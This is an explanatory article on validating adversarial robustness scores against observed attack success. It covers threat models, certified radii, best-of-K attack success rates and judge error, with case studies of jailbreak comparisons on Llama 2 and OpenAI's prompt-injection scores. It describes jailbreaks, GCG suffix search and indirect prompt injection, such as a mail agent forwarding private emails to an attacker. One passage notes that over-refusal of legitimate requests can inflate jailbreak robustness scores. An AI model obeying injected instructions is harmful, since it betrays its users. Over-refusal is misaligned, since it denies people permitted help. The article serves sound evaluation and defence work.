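# Validating adversarial robustness scores against observed attack success

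## Robustness scores, attacks and what it means to validate one against the other

A robustness score is any number meant to measure how well a machine learning model withstands deliberate attack. Developers publish such scores when they release a model, benchmarks rank models by them, and regulators have begun to rely on them. Testers validate a score by running attacks, or collecting the results of attacks by others, and comparing the number of successes with what the score led them to expect. Attack results are also measurements with their own errors, and these errors cause most of the difficulty in validating scores.

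### Attacks and threat models

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an adversarial example as a modified test input that makes a model misclassify or misbehave. Typically, an attacker changes a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, and an image classifier then misclassifies it. In 2013, two research groups independently showed how to find such inputs by following the model's gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each pixel on the model's error. Later researchers developed physical attacks, such as printed eyeglass frames that cause errors in face recognition and stickers that make classifiers mislabel road signs.

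Language models, which produce text in response to a prompt, have different weaknesses. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets the model to do something its rules forbid, such as answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually a third party who hides instructions in a web page, email or document that an AI system reads while working for someone else. This works because language models take in data and instructions through the same channel. It matters most for agents, which are systems that let a model use tools. For example, an agent with access to a mailbox might forward private emails to the attacker. Vassilev and colleagues call injection by a third party *indirect* prompt injection, to distinguish it from injection by the user.

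No system withstands every conceivable attacker, so a robustness score is meaningful only relative to a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources the attacker has. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to falsify or trivially false. The attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one. The maker of a malware detector may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, a black-box attacker can at most send it queries, and gray-box attackers fall in between. Carlini and colleagues advise assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule that cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle.

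For images, the usual restriction on what the attacker can change is a limit, ε, on the size of the alteration. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no pixel value may change by more than ε; under the ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length of the whole alteration may not exceed ε. Limits on the attacker's resources cover queries, computing time and labour. These limits determine which attacks refute a robustness claim. If developers claim robustness to ℓ2 changes of size up to 1.5, an attack that needs a change of size 3 may be worth knowing about, but it does not contradict the claim.

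Text has no equally natural measure of distance, so *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) builds a threat model for jailbreaks from a criterion for success, a distribution of harmful goals that the tester samples from, and the conditions under which the attacker works.

### Where the numbers come from

Many scores report the results of attacks. The usual score for classifiers is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still gets right when an attacker may alter each one within a set limit. RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers, estimates it with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, the most robust model listed in *VanillaBench* (2026) gets 93.6 percent of unaltered images right and 75.28 percent under attack when the limit, ε, is 8/255 of a pixel's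 range.

The common measure for language models and agents is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack goals or attempts that a judge counts as successful. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name is misleading because published rates usually count goals reached, so allowing more tries per goal raises the rate for the same system. They treat the ASR as a sample estimate of the attack success probability for stated goals, attackers and success criteria.

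Other scores rest on proof. A certified radius is a distance within which, for a given input, no alteration can change the model's answer. One way to obtain it is randomized smoothing. The system adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies every copy and returns the most common label. From the votes it computes p_lower, a cautious lower estimate of the probability that a noisy copy receives that label. The certified radius is then

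R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_lower),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If p_lower falls below one half, the system abstains. The experiments in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) use σ = 0.25, with 100 noisy copies to choose the label and 10,000 more to estimate p_lower. At p_lower = 0.9 the formula gives 0.25 × 1.28, a radius of about 0.32. Because p_lower comes from a sample, the guarantee carries a small chance of error, which these experiments set at 0.001. It also covers the vote over noisy copies and not the bare network underneath. Summed over a test set, such proofs give certified accuracy, which *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines as the proportion of inputs for which a verifier proves robustness within the limit. Carlini and colleagues add a limitation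 that is easy to forget: the proofs concern those particular inputs and leave every other input open.

The remaining scores are estimates that involve neither attack nor proof. CLEVER (2018) samples a model's gradients at random points around an input and estimates the distance to the nearest error. *GREAT Score* (2023) rates classifiers on images drawn from a generative model. In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) compare where an image has its edges with where the model's gradient is concentrated, hypothesizing that the two coincide more closely in robust models. These scores are attractive mostly for their speed. In the 2026 paper's timings, AutoAttack took 5.4 hours for one large classifier, while the paper's score ranked fourteen classifiers in 18 seconds.

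### What a failed attack proves

A successful attack shows that a weakness exists, since anyone with the same system can reproduce the failure with the same input. A failed attack may mean that no harmful input exists within the threat model, or that the attacker's search missed one. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that *no* attack works. Random testing is a poor substitute for a determined attacker. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1 percent chance of finding a failure.

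An attack can miss a model's weaknesses because of how the attack was implemented or because of the model's gradients. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) ran the same published attack from different software libraries and scored each version by how close it came to the best result of all the attacks in their study. One version scored 90.9 percent on CIFAR-10 and another scored 26 percent. A tester using the weaker version would have reported higher robustness for the same model. In gradient masking, the model's gradients are useless to an attack, but the model is still vulnerable. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) observe that a high robust accuracy from AutoAttack may reflect a strong defence or just a weak attack, and that the result doesn't show which.

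Failed attacks are informative about common failures but tell us very little about rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a test with no harmful answers should shift the odds between two possible rates of harmful answers, one half the other. If the rates are 1 percent and 0.5 percent, 520 independent prompts without a harmful answer multiply the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14, which is strong evidence. If the rates are 0.1 percent and 0.05 percent, the same result multiplies the odds by only 1.3. Even the stronger evidence applies only to that set of prompts and that testing procedure, and a more inventive attacker may do better.

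For a classifier the asymmetry takes an exact form. Let r*(x) be the size of the smallest alteration that makes the model misclassify input x. If an attack finds an alteration of size d(x) that works, the smallest one cannot be larger. If a proof gives a certified radius c(x), the smallest one cannot lie inside it. Hence

c(x) ≤ r*(x) ≤ d(x).

The attack gives an upper bound on the true distance and the certificate gives a lower bound, so better attacks and better proofs both narrow the gap. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) compares the two on 82 inputs to a model that outputs numbers rather than classes. The distance found by attack was on average 3.4 times the certified one, and no certified radius exceeded the corresponding attack distance. A single genuine exception would have meant a mistake in the proof or the code, so the comparison is also a useful check for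 such errors. It is not possible to tell from the factor of 3.4 alone which bound is loose. The attack may have missed smaller alterations, or the certificate may have failed to prove robustness that exists, a limitation of loose certificates that the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes.

Attack-free estimates have no fixed place in this chain. CLEVER estimates the lower bound, but *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) points out that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". The estimate can exceed the true distance, and the user gets no warning when it does.

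### A worked example

Suppose a model classifies 950 of 1,000 clean images correctly, and 600 correctly after an attacker alters them within the limit. Its robust accuracy is 600/1,000, or 60 percent. The attack succeeded on 350 of the 950 images that the model first got right, so the ASR among those images is 350/950, or 36.8 percent. The two figures are consistent, since 0.95 × (1 − 0.368) = 0.60.

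They are still easy to confuse, and papers use different denominators. The formula in Cinà and colleagues divides by all the images and counts every misclassification within the limit, including the 50 images that were wrong from the start. It would give 400/1,000, or 40 percent. A reader comparing that 40 percent with another laboratory's 36.8 percent might conclude that the second model was more robust, when both figures could come from the same model in the same test. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) warns of this mismatch in its own results. In one setting, 91.4 percent of the inputs first classified correctly survived the attack, while certified accuracy over all inputs was 67.5 percent, so part of that gap may come from the different denominators.

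The bounds also apply to these percentages. If a verifier proved 420 of the 1,000 images safe within the same limit, true robust accuracy on this test set would lie between 42 and 60 percent. A score that put it at 70 percent would be wrong, while a score of 50 percent would be consistent with the evidence but not confirmed by it.

### Order and level

Validation can show that a score ranks systems correctly or that its values are accurate, but a score that passes one test may fail the other. The table below uses invented data to compare the measured attack success rate (ASR) of four models with the rates predicted by two scores, X and Y.

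| Model | Observed ASR | Predicted by X | Predicted by Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 3% | 39% |
| B | 34% | 5% | 37% |
| C | 38% | 8% | 35% |
| D | 42% | 12% | 33% |
| Average | 36% | 7% | 36% |
| Rank correlation with observed ASR | | 1 | −1 |

Rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, on a scale from −1 to 1. The most common version, Spearman's, is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)) when there are no ties, where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Score X orders the models perfectly, so its correlation is 1, but a reader who took its numbers at face value would expect about one attack in fourteen to succeed when more than one in three does. Agreement between predicted and observed rates is called calibration. Score Y is calibrated only on average. It predicts the average rate exactly, but it is nine points too high for model A and nine too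 low for model D, and it ranks the models in reverse order. Someone choosing among the four models could therefore use X but not Y. X would still mislead someone deciding whether model A is safe enough to release, because that decision depends on the success rate itself.

Real scores show the same split between order and level. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) measures a large collection of image classifiers with two attack protocols. The two protocols ranked the models fairly similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.64, but the average robustness score fell from 0.2 to 0.04 when AutoAttack replaced the milder protocol. The order can also change with the size of the alterations an attack is allowed to make. When Scionis and colleagues varied this limit for ℓ2 alterations, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places.

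The evidence for most attack-free scores concerns only how they rank models. Wang and colleagues report that their score agrees with attack-based rankings on 83.72 percent of pairs of models on average, so it misorders about one pair in six, compared with one in two for random guessing. They treat the attack results as a reference, not as the truth about robustness, and their score is not a rate that can be compared with an ASR. The term "calibration" can mislead, because in this work it does not mean adjusting the level of a score. *GREAT Score* tunes a setting to maximise rank correlation with attack results, and the "calibrated" version of Wang and colleagues' score uses models whose order is already known.

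The asymmetry between successful and failed attacks also matters when judging a score's level. Suppose X and Y were meant to predict the success rate of the strongest attacker within the threat model. X predicted 3 percent for model A and the testers reached 30, so X is wrong, sampling error aside. Y predicted 39 percent. The nine-point gap may be an error in Y, or the testers may have missed weaknesses that a stronger attacker would find.

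## Stating what the score is meant to predict

The verdict on score X depended on what X was meant to predict, which the example stipulated was the success rate of the strongest attacker within the threat model. Suppose the makers of X had instead meant the success rate of a single try. A goal with a 3 percent chance of success on each try has about a 31 percent chance of at least one success in twelve tries. If all goals were alike, testers who allowed twelve tries and measured 30 percent would have found almost exactly what X predicted.

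Attack results are often just as vague. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the jailbreak literature and found that papers often define the attack success rate ambiguously and that the published code often omits the calculation. They recommend first stating what quantity the rate estimates. Their example is a medical trial in which 65 percent of patients survive three years on a new treatment and 40 percent on the standard one. Doctors want to know about future patients, so they use these rates to estimate survival probabilities in a wider population. If the researchers had instead compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the standard one, the comparison would have been invalid however many patients they enrolled.

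### The definition in symbols

Chouldechova and colleagues write the three parts of their threat model for jailbreaks as M = (s, D, C).

- **s** is the success criterion. It takes a harmful request P and the system's response R, and returns 1 if the response is undesirable behaviour and 0 if it is not. It stands for the ruling of an ideal expert, whom testers hardly ever have.
- **D** is the goal distribution, which gives the probability of drawing each harmful request P.
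- **C** stands for the conditions: the attacker's resources, information and constraints, and anything else that governs how the attack proceeds.

If the attacker gets one try per goal, the attack success probability is

α = Pr[ s(L(τ(P)); P) = 1 ], with P drawn from D.

L is the system under test, including its settings. The attack τ turns the request P into the prompt the attacker sends, and L(τ(P)) is the system's response. The criterion s compares that response with P, because a disguised prompt can produce an answer unrelated to what the attacker wanted.

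Nobody can compute α directly. Testers use a judge J in place of s and a list of n requests in place of D, and they report

ASR = (1/n) · Σ J(L(τ(Pᵢ)); Pᵢ),

which is the share of the n requests for which the judge returns 1.

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together are enough for a meaningful comparison of two ASRs. The first, conceptual coherence, is that comparing the underlying probabilities would support the claim. The second, measurement validity, is that each ASR soundly measures its own probability. Both conditions also apply when comparing a score with an ASR. The score has to predict the same α that the test estimates, and the test has to estimate it properly.

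A precise definition is necessary but not sufficient. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a tester who counts an attack as successful whenever the response contains the word "hibiscus". A computer could apply this criterion without error, but the resulting success rate would be worthless as evidence about safety.

The conditions C are the easiest part to leave out, and they can determine the result. They include the system against which the attackers developed their attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied a model released in September, gives results for a fixed set of jailbreaks. GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3 percent of the high-risk biological requests, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8 percent. OpenAI had instructed automated attackers to write these prompts to get past earlier GPT models. It therefore expected the older models to do badly and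 warns that their figures do not represent real traffic. The 5.8 percent is a poor estimate of how GPT-5.6 Sol would fare against attacks that were not aimed at earlier models, and the gap between the two models is a poor estimate of how much harder it is to develop new attacks against Astra.

### One try against 392

The definition should also include the number of tries per goal, since mishandling it has led to errors in published comparisons. Chouldechova and colleagues re-analyse one such comparison, in which Huang and colleagues tested two jailbreak methods on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. Huang and colleagues' own method, Generation Exploitation, reached an ASR of 0.89, while the established method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), reached 0.31. They concluded that their method was more effective.

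The 0.31 for GCG is a one-shot rate, while the 0.89 for Generation Exploitation is in effect a best-of-392 rate. GCG searches for a suffix to add to the request. Huang and colleagues ran the search for 500 steps per request, generated one response with the final suffix and had the judge rule on it. Generation Exploitation varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. Huang and colleagues drew eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and a second model then selected the most promising one for the judge. In their own experiments, Chouldechova and colleagues found that this selection step lowers the rate only modestly compared with letting the judge see every response.

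The effect of extra tries follows from a short calculation. Let p be the probability that a single try at a given goal succeeds, and suppose that tries are independent. One try fails with probability 1 − p, so all K tries fail with probability (1 − p)^K, and at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each try succeeds with probability p = 0.01 and the attacker makes K = 392 independent tries, the chance that every try fails is 0.99^392, or about 0.02. The attack therefore has about a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

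This removes the evidence for ranking either method above the other, but it doesn't show that GCG is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test that would also give GCG 392 tries, using 392 of the 500 suffixes its search passes through. Real attackers do retry, and a method that makes retrying easy arguably deserves credit for it. That is a good reason to report best-of-K rates and to compare methods given equal resources, but it doesn't justify a comparison in which only one method may retry.

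Repeating an unmodified request can work about as well as a sophisticated jailbreak. Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, allowing about 50 tries per goal, and compared them with a baseline of unmodified requests tried once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in that study, the baseline scored 0.31. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unmodified requests to the same model 50 times each, with a setting that makes its responses highly varied, and reached 0.83. The best jailbreak in the original study scored 0.88, and most of the others scored below 0.6 on Llama 2. The 0.83 and 0.88 are not strictly comparable because Chouldechova and colleagues used a different judge, but they expect the two judges to mostly agree. They recommend that anyone reporting a best-of-K rate for a new jailbreak should first show that it beats plain repetition.

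If a robustness score predicts the success of single attempts, testers who report best-of-50 rates will seem to refute it even when it is sound. If they report one-shot rates, they may seem to confirm a score that its users take as a prediction about persistent attackers.

### What the average hides

Readers cannot use the formula to work out success rates over several attempts from the one-shot rate alone, because p differs from goal to goal and the average does not show how it varies.

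Two systems with the same one-shot rate of 1 percent can have very different best-of-100 rates. In the first system, every prompt has p = 0.01, so the best-of-100 rate is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 percent. In the second, one prompt in a hundred always succeeds and the others never do, so the rate is still 1 percent after 100 tries per prompt. The owner of the second system can look for the weak prompt and fix it, but the owner of the first has a small weakness on every prompt and might do better to limit retries.

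These two cases are the extremes. If p̄ is the average one-shot probability over all goals and tries are independent, the best-of-K rate α_K always satisfies

p̄ ≤ α_K ≤ 1 − (1 − p̄)^K.

The lower bound holds because extra tries cannot undo a success. The upper bound holds because 1 − (1 − p)^K rises steeply and then flattens as p grows. Goals with a high p gain little from more tries, so any variation in p between goals lowers the average below what identical goals would give. The bounds move far apart for larger K, and forecasts beyond the tested number of tries depend on how p is distributed across goals, especially those where it is tiny but not zero.

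Chouldechova and colleagues observed this spread in an experiment with 100 harmful requests from the dataset of Huang and colleagues. They drew 49 responses to each request under each of 49 settings, using the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2. The settings included temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. The one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate climbed as temperature rose. The bounds above allow a best-of-49 rate anywhere from 0.2 to almost 1 when the one-shot rate is 0.2.

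The estimates for individual prompts explain the climb. As temperature rose, p fell for many prompts, while more prompts moved from practically zero to slightly above it. These changes cancelled out in the average but not after 49 tries, because repeated tries turn a small p into a much larger chance of at least one success but make no difference when p is zero. Huang and colleagues had concluded that certain settings make the models more vulnerable. The new experiment partly contradicts this, since over most of the range the settings raised the measured rate only when combined with many tries.

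Testers can recover the spread later only if they keep the result of every try, not just the final percentage. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments because reanalysing logged data was not enough for their case study.

### Requests that are not harmful

A test can also go wrong in its choice of goals, before any attack begins. The 160 requests of Chu and colleagues cover 16 categories of forbidden use drawn from the usage policies of large AI providers, with ten requests in each. Sent unmodified, without any attack, the requests succeeded between 31 and 52 percent of the time depending on the model, and 80 to 94 percent of the time in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many are harmless, which explains the high rates without assuming that the models were very unsafe. The adult content category, for example, includes requests for tips on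 using adult dating apps and for an explanation of how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. A model that answers these would not break the providers' rules on any reasonable reading.

They checked each of the ten requests in the political activities category against OpenAI's policy. Complying with one would clearly break the policy, seven are borderline, and two are clearly allowed. Chu and colleagues had reported an ASR above 80 percent in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and treated it as a breach of an explicit prohibition. But if the judge counted compliance as success, a model that answered only the two harmless requests would have an ASR of 20 percent. If it also answered the seven borderline requests, its ASR would be 90 percent, even though it still refused the only clear violation.

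The list of requests does not represent D, the distribution of goals that would be harmful to fulfil. A larger sample of the same kind would only estimate the wrong quantity more precisely. The error also rewards over-refusal, because a model that refuses everything near a sensitive subject will look robust. OpenAI similarly acknowledges that GPT-6 Luna, the smallest model in its GPT-6 family, may owe some of its higher scores against jailbreaks to a tendency to refuse legitimate requests too. Testers should have someone check every goal against the written success criterion before the attacks begin. They should also check the judge, since a judge that makes different errors on different systems can make equally robust systems score differently.

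### GPT-6 Sol's 97.13 percent

Recent prompt injection scores for two OpenAI models show how much a precise-looking percentage can leave unspecified. On October 7, 2026, OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, a safety update on two models it was then bringing to ChatGPT. 鲍 reports in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, an article about the update for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, that GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13 percent on indirect prompt injection and GPT-6 Luna scored 95.80 percent. The attacks came from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models.

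OpenAI had explained its GPT-Red tests in the Astra card a month earlier. The score for indirect attacks is the "defender success rate averaged per defender query", so a higher score is better. If the October figure uses the same definition, attacks succeeded on 2.87 percent of queries.

That specifies the channel of attack, the attacker and the method of averaging, but not how many tries an attacker gets at each goal, which goals count and in what proportions, or whether the failures cluster on a few goals. If each query is one independent try, the bounds put the best-of-10 rate between 2.87 and 25 percent, and the best-of-100 rate between 2.87 and 95 percent. A company that exposes an agent to a stream of outside email needs to know where in those ranges its system lies, and it cannot learn this from the published average.

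The same card uses one name for two quantities. In its multiturn jailbreak tests, OpenAI also reports a defender success rate, but there the model succeeds only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all n of the attacker's attempts, so the rate is one minus a best-of-n rate. A reader who compared a multiturn jailbreak score with an injection score would repeat the mistake made with the 0.89 and the 0.31.

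Another condition to record is that OpenAI used GPT-Red to generate prompt injections for training GPT-5.6 and continued the approach with the GPT-6 models. GPT-5.6 became highly resistant to GPT-Red's attacks. A high score against GPT-Red therefore shows that the training worked against this attacker. The score alone does not show how well that resistance carries over to other attackers, but the Astra card has some evidence on this.

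OpenAI's card reports that the score on its own indirect test rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent. The lower score leaves 3.77 percent, which matches the attack success rate that TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan, a company that builds tests of this kind, also tried both models on 1,810 selected injection attacks and estimated the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. The table adds the highest best-of-15 rate possible under the formula, given the GPT-Red averages.

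| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per query against GPT-Red | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Highest best-of-15 rate this allows | 43.8% | 3.1% |
| Gray Swan's estimated best-of-15 rate | 27.0% | 8.5% |

The number of tries alone could explain the difference between the two tests for GPT-5.6 Sol, but not for Astra, whose 8.5 percent is well above the ceiling of 3.1 percent. The attacks, goals, success criteria or safeguards must have differed in a way that affected the results. Failures also fell about eighteenfold on OpenAI's test but only about threefold on Gray Swan's. Both tests show a real improvement, but anyone who used the GPT-Red score to predict results against Gray Swan's attacks would have been too optimistic. It is sensible to treat GPT-6 Sol's 97.13 percent with the same caution.

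Comparisons between OpenAI's own scores also need care. GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99 percent on direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) subtracts one score from the other and treats the 2.86 points as the gap in the model's defences. This is weak evidence that indirect injection is the greater danger for agents, though it may well be. The two tests have different goals and different criteria for success, so the difference in scores reflects everything that changed between them, not only the channel of attack.

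Lastly, a prediction needs a version and a date, because the name "GPT-6 Sol" alone does not make clear which system's failures count against it. OpenAI had described a GPT-6 Sol in September, before the October update, and on November 17 it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI also warns that its comparison values for earlier models may come from later versions than those it tested at launch.

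### A specification for an email agent

A challenge described by the blogger Willison shows how a few of these entries look in practice. People made 6,000 attempts to get an email agent to leak a secret, and none succeeded. The agent ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and its instructions forbade it to reveal credentials, run commands or change its own files because of anything in an email. The model, the instructions, the goal and the number of attempts are all clear. But every attempt had the same goal, so the result is strong evidence about leaking that secret and only weak evidence about whether an email could make the agent delete a message. The result surprised Willison, but he still advises against deploying a system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

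A vendor who wants a score that others can test has to fill in more. The entries below are invented examples for an agent that reads and answers a company's mail.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Agent version 3.2 of November 1, 2026, with its model version, instructions and default settings; tools to read, search, send and delete mail; the vendor's injection filter on; no human approval before an action |
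| User's task | The user asks for a summary of unread mail and replies to routine questions |
| Attacker | An outsider who can send mail to the inbox; knows the agent's design and instructions; sees only the replies it sends back |
| Goals | 200 harmful goals, a random sample from a list of 1,000: disclosing a planted secret, sending a message in the user's name, deleting mail, changing payment details. Two reviewers have checked each against the company's written policy |
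| Tries | Ten emails per goal. The attacker may rewrite the email after each try; the testers restore the mailbox to its original state |
| Success criterion | The server log shows that the agent completed the forbidden action. A draft or a stated intention does not count |
| Rate | Share of the 200 goals that the attacker reaches at least once in ten tries, with the one-shot rate and the log of every try alongside |
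| Prediction | A best-of-10 rate of 5 percent or less |

Some of these choices could reasonably be made differently. A bank might count a draft as a success if its staff tend to approve drafts without reading them. Others might weight the goals by the damage they would cause, since a simple share counts a deleted newsletter and a redirected payment equally. Because the attacker learns from each failure, the tries are not independent, so the testers have to measure the best-of-10 rate by making all ten tries and cannot derive it from the one-shot rate.

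With the entries fixed, a prediction of 5 percent means that attackers should reach at most about 10 of the 200 goals. If they reach 30, the vendor cannot claim that the prediction covered only single tries or assumed the filter was off. If the vendor changes the model the following week, the 30 failures remain evidence about version 3.2, but the new version needs its own prediction and test.

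## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

In the specification for the email agent, a server log showed whether each attack had succeeded. Testers of language models seldom have such clear evidence. A person, a rule or another model has to judge whether each response gave the attacker what they wanted, and these judgments are sometimes wrong. When real successes are rare, the mistakes can outnumber them.

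### Verdicts from a program

To decide whether an attack on an image classifier succeeded, a program compares the predicted class with the correct one. This takes little compute, and the result is exact as long as the alteration has not changed what the picture shows. Testers rely on the limit ε to prevent such changes. The comparison does not measure how serious an error is, so mistaking a cat for a dog counts as much as mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

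Tests of agents can judge whether an attack succeeded by checking the final state of the system, such as whether a message went out, a file disappeared or a payment detail changed. These checks find only what their designer thought to look for. For example, a program that searches sent mail for a planted secret will miss a paraphrase of it. The final state also looks the same whether the agent resisted the attack or a tool crashed before the agent could obey.

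The simplest automatic method for text is string matching, which counts an attack as successful unless the response opens with a stock refusal phrase. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) gives the example of a model asked to write an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent. The model warned parents about the danger instead, but it didn't use a stock phrase, so string matching would count the attack as successful. On a set of incoherent responses that people had labelled as failures, the method counted every one as a success. According to *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026), filters for toxic language can also misjudge attacks, because a response can be toxic without answering the request, and a dangerous answer can use neutral language.

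### Useless answers and StrongREJECT

A response that isn't a refusal may still be useless to the attacker. In Huang and colleagues' comparison of jailbreak methods, the judge flagged some responses as successful even though they contained only a marker for an unknown word or for the end of the text. Huang and colleagues had to filter these out, according to Chouldechova and colleagues. This error may be especially common with attacks that add strings of nonsense to a request, because they can make a model produce rambling text.

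StrongREJECT, which Souly and colleagues published in 2024, addressed the problem with a scoring rubric. As Mu describes it, a language model first decides whether the response is a refusal, which scores zero. The model rates any other response on how specific and convincing it is, and the ratings combine into a score from 0 to 1. The rubric is now a common baseline, but how well it works depends on the model that applies it. Mu used a model with 27 billion parameters, and StrongREJECT came second among six judges. When Davis and colleagues used three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, refusals scored about 0.3 on average instead of zero.

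### People and models as judges

Human raters can recognise a useless answer, but they need rules for deciding whether an attack succeeded. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of commercial models by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the rules its raters used. A response counts as a success only if it gives specific, usable guidance towards the attacker's own goal. It still counts if it opens with a refusal and then gives the guidance, but a harmful answer to a different question does not count. For technical requests, the response must be specific enough for an expert to check. However, the raters were not subject experts and did not establish whether the guidance would work.

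Even careful raters sometimes disagree. Two people independently labelled a fifth of the responses in that study and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Labelling thousands of responses by hand is expensive, so many testers use a language model as the judge. The choice of judge can greatly change the reported ASR. Davis and colleagues ran I-GCG, a refinement of GCG, with three different judges, each given the same yes-or-no question. The reported ASR was 6 percent with Qwen 3.5 9B, 10 percent with Ministral 3 8B and 88 percent with Gemma 4 12B. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in attack success, because the judge also guided the attack, so each figure comes from a separate run. Larger judges may also vary less.

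Davis and colleagues propose a judge that reconstructs the request from the response alone, then compares this reconstruction and several decoys with the original request. The range for I-GCG shrank to 36–48 percent. The method rarely counts a refusal as a success, but it misses many real successes in which the response is too incomplete to reconstruct the request.

### How judge errors change the rate

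Let a be the true probability that a try succeeds. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Among all tries, a share a succeeds, and the judge flags a fraction TPR of those. The remaining share, 1 − a, fails, and the judge flags a fraction FPR of those. Adding the two gives

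expected ASR = TPR · a + FPR · (1 − a).

If a system never fails, its expected attack success rate equals the judge's false positive rate. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra failed on 0.21 percent of queries in a test against GPT-Red. For comparison, a judge with a false positive rate of 0.21 percent would, on average, produce the same figure for a system that never failed.

Solving for a gives

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR),

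which makes sense only if the TPR exceeds the FPR. Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on medical screening, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models as judges.

Suppose the judge has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.08, and it reports an attack success rate of 10 percent. The corrected rate is (0.10 − 0.08) / (0.90 − 0.08), or about 2.4 percent. In 1,000 attempts, about 24 would be real successes. The judge would flag about 22 of them along with 78 failed attempts, so nearly four in five flagged responses would be false alarms. When the true success rate is above 44 percent, this judge misses more successes than it raises false alarms, so it underestimates the rate.

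The corrected figure looks more precise than it is. Suppose the testers estimated the FPR from 100 failed attacks, eight of which the judge flagged as successes. A 95 percent confidence interval for the FPR runs from about 4 to 15 percent. If the FPR were 4 percent, the corrected rate would be about 7 percent. If it were 10 percent or more, every flagged response could be a false alarm, and the corrected rate would be zero. The data are therefore consistent with either a serious weakness or none.

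Running the judge on more responses hardly makes the estimate more precise. With 1,000 judged responses and hand-labelled samples of 100 failures and 100 successes, about 89 percent of the variance comes from uncertainty about the judge's false positive rate (FPR), according to Lee and colleagues' variance formula. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, testers would need about 4,200 hand-labelled failures to reduce the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) to half a percentage point.

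Repeated tries make false positives more damaging. If a judge has an FPR of 2 percent and its errors are independent, an attacker who fails 100 times at a goal still has an 87 percent chance of at least one response being marked as a success. A best-of-100 rate would then be high for almost any system. The formula above applies only to single tries, so it cannot correct this.

### Equal accuracy, unequal scores

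A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still make one look safer. Chouldechova and colleagues give this example of two systems with the same true success probability:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success probability | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |

For system A, the expected ASR is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46. For system B, it is 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60. The whole gap arises because the judge misses more successes on A and raises more false alarms on B.

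Correcting both scores with the judge's average error rates (a TPR of 0.83 and an FPR of 0.23) would widen the false gap between them from 14 points to 23, since 0.46 would become 0.38 and 0.60 would become 0.62. Only correcting each score with the judge's rates for that system gives 0.50 for both.

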